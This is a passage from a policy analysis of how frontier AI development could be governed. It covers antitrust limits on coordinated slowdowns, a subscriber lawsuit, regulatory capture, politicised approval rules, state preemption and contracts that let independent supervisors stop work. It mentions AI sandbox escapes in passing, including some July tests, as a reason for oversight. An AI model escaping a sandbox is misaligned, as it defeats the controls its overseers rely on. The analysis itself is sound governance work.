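| Write a shared standard for sandboxes or monitoring | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
| Agree on a compute cap, a waiting period or release dates | High, because a court might not consider the safety benefits |
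| Obey a law that sets the same cap or waiting period | Low, because the companies haven't agreed to anything |

A speed limit needs a statute much more than the other instruments do. Liability requires no cooperation among companies, and a company can write a safety plan or apply for approval without consulting its rivals.

The arrangement least likely to hold up is a slowdown agreed between rivals, and subscribers have already sued over an alleged one. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly backed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI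 and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July employees' statement. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement existed, which is harder than showing that several executives praised the same essay. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to stay out of any meeting about the pace of AI development.

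AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". It also quotes the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, who thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

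Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though at least one was open to it. Most thought guidance from regulators would help, such as letters telling companies whether a specific plan is acceptable. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

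Antitrust guidance would be enough for most joint safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. In 2014 the government issued a policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, and a similar one could cover sandbox escapes. But guidance only describes what the agencies will do. Private plaintiffs could still sue, so it wouldn't make a pact on speed legally safe.

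The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for labs that cooperate on security, provided they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. These releases would give the public something in return for the exemption and help smaller competitors. But the models would also be available to everyone else, including China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

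### How an industry captures its regulator

Ferguson's remark about moats draws on an old idea in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, particularly when it keeps out competitors. A few companies share the gains and can easily organize to get them, while the costs are spread so widely that hardly anyone resists.

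Suppose a rule would earn five AI companies $200 million each by keeping rivals out, and cost 200 million customers $10 each. The companies gain $1 billion and the customers lose $2 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for it, and almost no customer would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $10.

Licensing fits the theory best because it directly controls who can enter the market. If approval costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it, while a startup with $100 million in revenue spends 20%. The high revenue and spending thresholds in recent bills largely spare startups this burden, but not a company that has just become large enough to challenge the leaders.

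| Instrument | How the largest companies could benefit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | It can preserve their lead over smaller rivals. | Covering only companies at the frontier, so that others can catch up |
| Approval | Its fixed costs and delays discourage new competitors. | High thresholds and shared testing tools |
| Private standards | They pay for the standards body and supply its experts. | Pooled funding and an independent majority on the board |
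| Safety plans | They can write vague limits that cost them nothing. | Minimum commitments set by law |
| Liability | They can afford long lawsuits. | Clear rules that make cases quicker and cheaper |

Companies that fund the body that sets their standards can influence it without breaking any rules. They can supply most of the technical evidence, hire its staff later, or complain about its budget. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest finding out who can fire the supervisor and who pays its pension. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft. They also concede that the largest labs can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight, and that shared services for smaller developers would reduce but not remove this advantage.

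Liability avoids some of these problems because judges and juries hear one case at a time and don't depend on the industry for their budgets. But a developer that can spend $30 million on a defense may persuade a victim with a $5 million claim to settle for little or give up, and a small AI company could go bankrupt defending a case it would have won. On the other hand, a small company with few assets has less to lose from causing a disaster, so liability doesn't consistently favor large firms. The greater danger is that the industry persuades Congress to limit its liability, which would take only one successful lobbying campaign.

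A speed limit is an unreliable way to protect the leading AI companies. Cheaper competitors catch up if the limit applies only to the leaders. A limit on every company may protect the current ranking, but each one also gives up most of its research into better models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are genuine, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and have commercial reasons to want rules.

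A company's motive doesn't show whether its warning is right, and the details of its proposal are better evidence of what it wants. A company that asks mainly for limits on cheaper rivals, or for immunity from lawsuits, deserves more suspicion than one that gives something up by accepting strict audits of its own research.

### Using safety rules against a disfavored company

Officials with the power to stop a dangerous model could also stop a model because its developer had criticized the president. The risk of such abuse is greatest when the rule depends on judgment, which is why Lifland and colleagues consider a risk cap easier to abuse than a compute limit. Nobody could prove that a political appointee had pushed a company's estimated risk just over the cap. But if a company may use up to 5% of its compute for capability research and its audited logs record 4%, an official who accused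 it of breaking the rule would have to explain why the logs were wrong.

Officials could also abuse a numerical limit by setting the threshold so that it covers only one company, exempting a company they favor, or auditing an opponent every month. But these choices are fairly visible, and competitors can challenge them.

Assessments of alignment are the easiest to politicize, because they concern how a model should behave. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, the Institute for Law & AI describes a growing federal effort to influence the values of AI models, including an executive order on "woke AI". The institute expects politicians to target the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out their models' values, because a legislative aide can edit them without technical knowledge and the edits affect everything a later model learns. The First Amendment would block much of this, but the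 government could still refuse to buy models whose values it disliked. An approval law would be safer if it let regulators judge only specific dangers, such as whether a model breaks into other people's computers.

The list of safeguards in *Who Can Say No?* is useful for any regulator with the power to stop work:

- The law says in advance what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts.
- An official can order a short emergency stop, but only an independent body can extend it.
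- The company has a fast right of appeal.
- The supervisor publishes every override, with a name and a reason.
- The supervisor also records decisions not to act, and someone else reviews them.

The last safeguard matters because a regulator can also favor a company by leaving it alone, and timidity has the same effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

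Approval rules need these safeguards most. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June showed how much an agency can do even under a law written for another purpose. Liability gives officials less control because private victims can sue and judges decide the cases, although state attorneys general can choose politically convenient targets. Private certifiers put some distance between politicians and companies, but a government can still pressure a certifier if it can cancel the certifier's license. Safety plans are the hardest to abuse, mainly because they give the government little power.

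### Whether federal law should override the states

State laws provide some protection against capture and abuse, because a company would have to win over many legislatures and a president can't direct a state regulator. They also make it harder to have one consistent rule.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that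 this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use for judging frontier safety laws, which cover only a handful of companies.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that states can try different approaches while Congress does nothing. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

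Congress has so far refused to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

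The FRONTIER Act would override state law more narrowly. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable law, which should still allow ordinary negligence claims. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which would be hard if a state required faster incident reports but fewer audits.

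For safety plans, audits and liability, a federal minimum that states can exceed is the better choice, because Congress may write weak rules and then take years to revise them. But a limit on compute to slow AI development makes sense only as a federal rule, because a company could move its training to another state, and a state can't negotiate with China.

The November elections made federal legislation more likely but not certain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to join them. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which may act sooner than Congress.

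### What a contract can do before there is a law

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a first step that doesn't require Congress to act. Each lab would publish who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and how long each new model took to build and to check. A lab could do this on its own, without revealing how its models work or agreeing to slow down.

The next step would be a contract that lets an independent supervisor stop a few specific actions, such as starting a training run above a compute threshold, releasing a model above a certain capability level or letting agents work outside a sandbox. Labs would pay into a common fund so that no lab employed its own supervisor. Anthropic already gives METR's evaluators access much like an employee's, so it could also give them the power to stop work.

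Banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, banks in New York belonged to a clearing house that examined its members when rumors spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislation later took over this role.

A contract can also cross borders, and it puts the decision in the hands of someone other than a politician. Its weakness is that it binds only the companies that sign, and it is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A lab that faced a stop worth years of work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with labs that had no supervisor. They accept that this would hold only willing companies, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs a statute. (Three of them work on tools for reviewing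 decisions, as they disclose, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.)

Antitrust law could also be a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of labs had joined, so that the first to sign wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. But competitors would then be agreeing on conditions under which all of them must stop, and a court might see this as a limit on output. Separate contracts that each lab signed for its own reasons would be safer, as would advance written approval from the Justice Department. A contract that covered only sandbox escapes would be easier to defend than one that set the pace of training, and it would have given someone outside OpenAI the power to stop the July tests.
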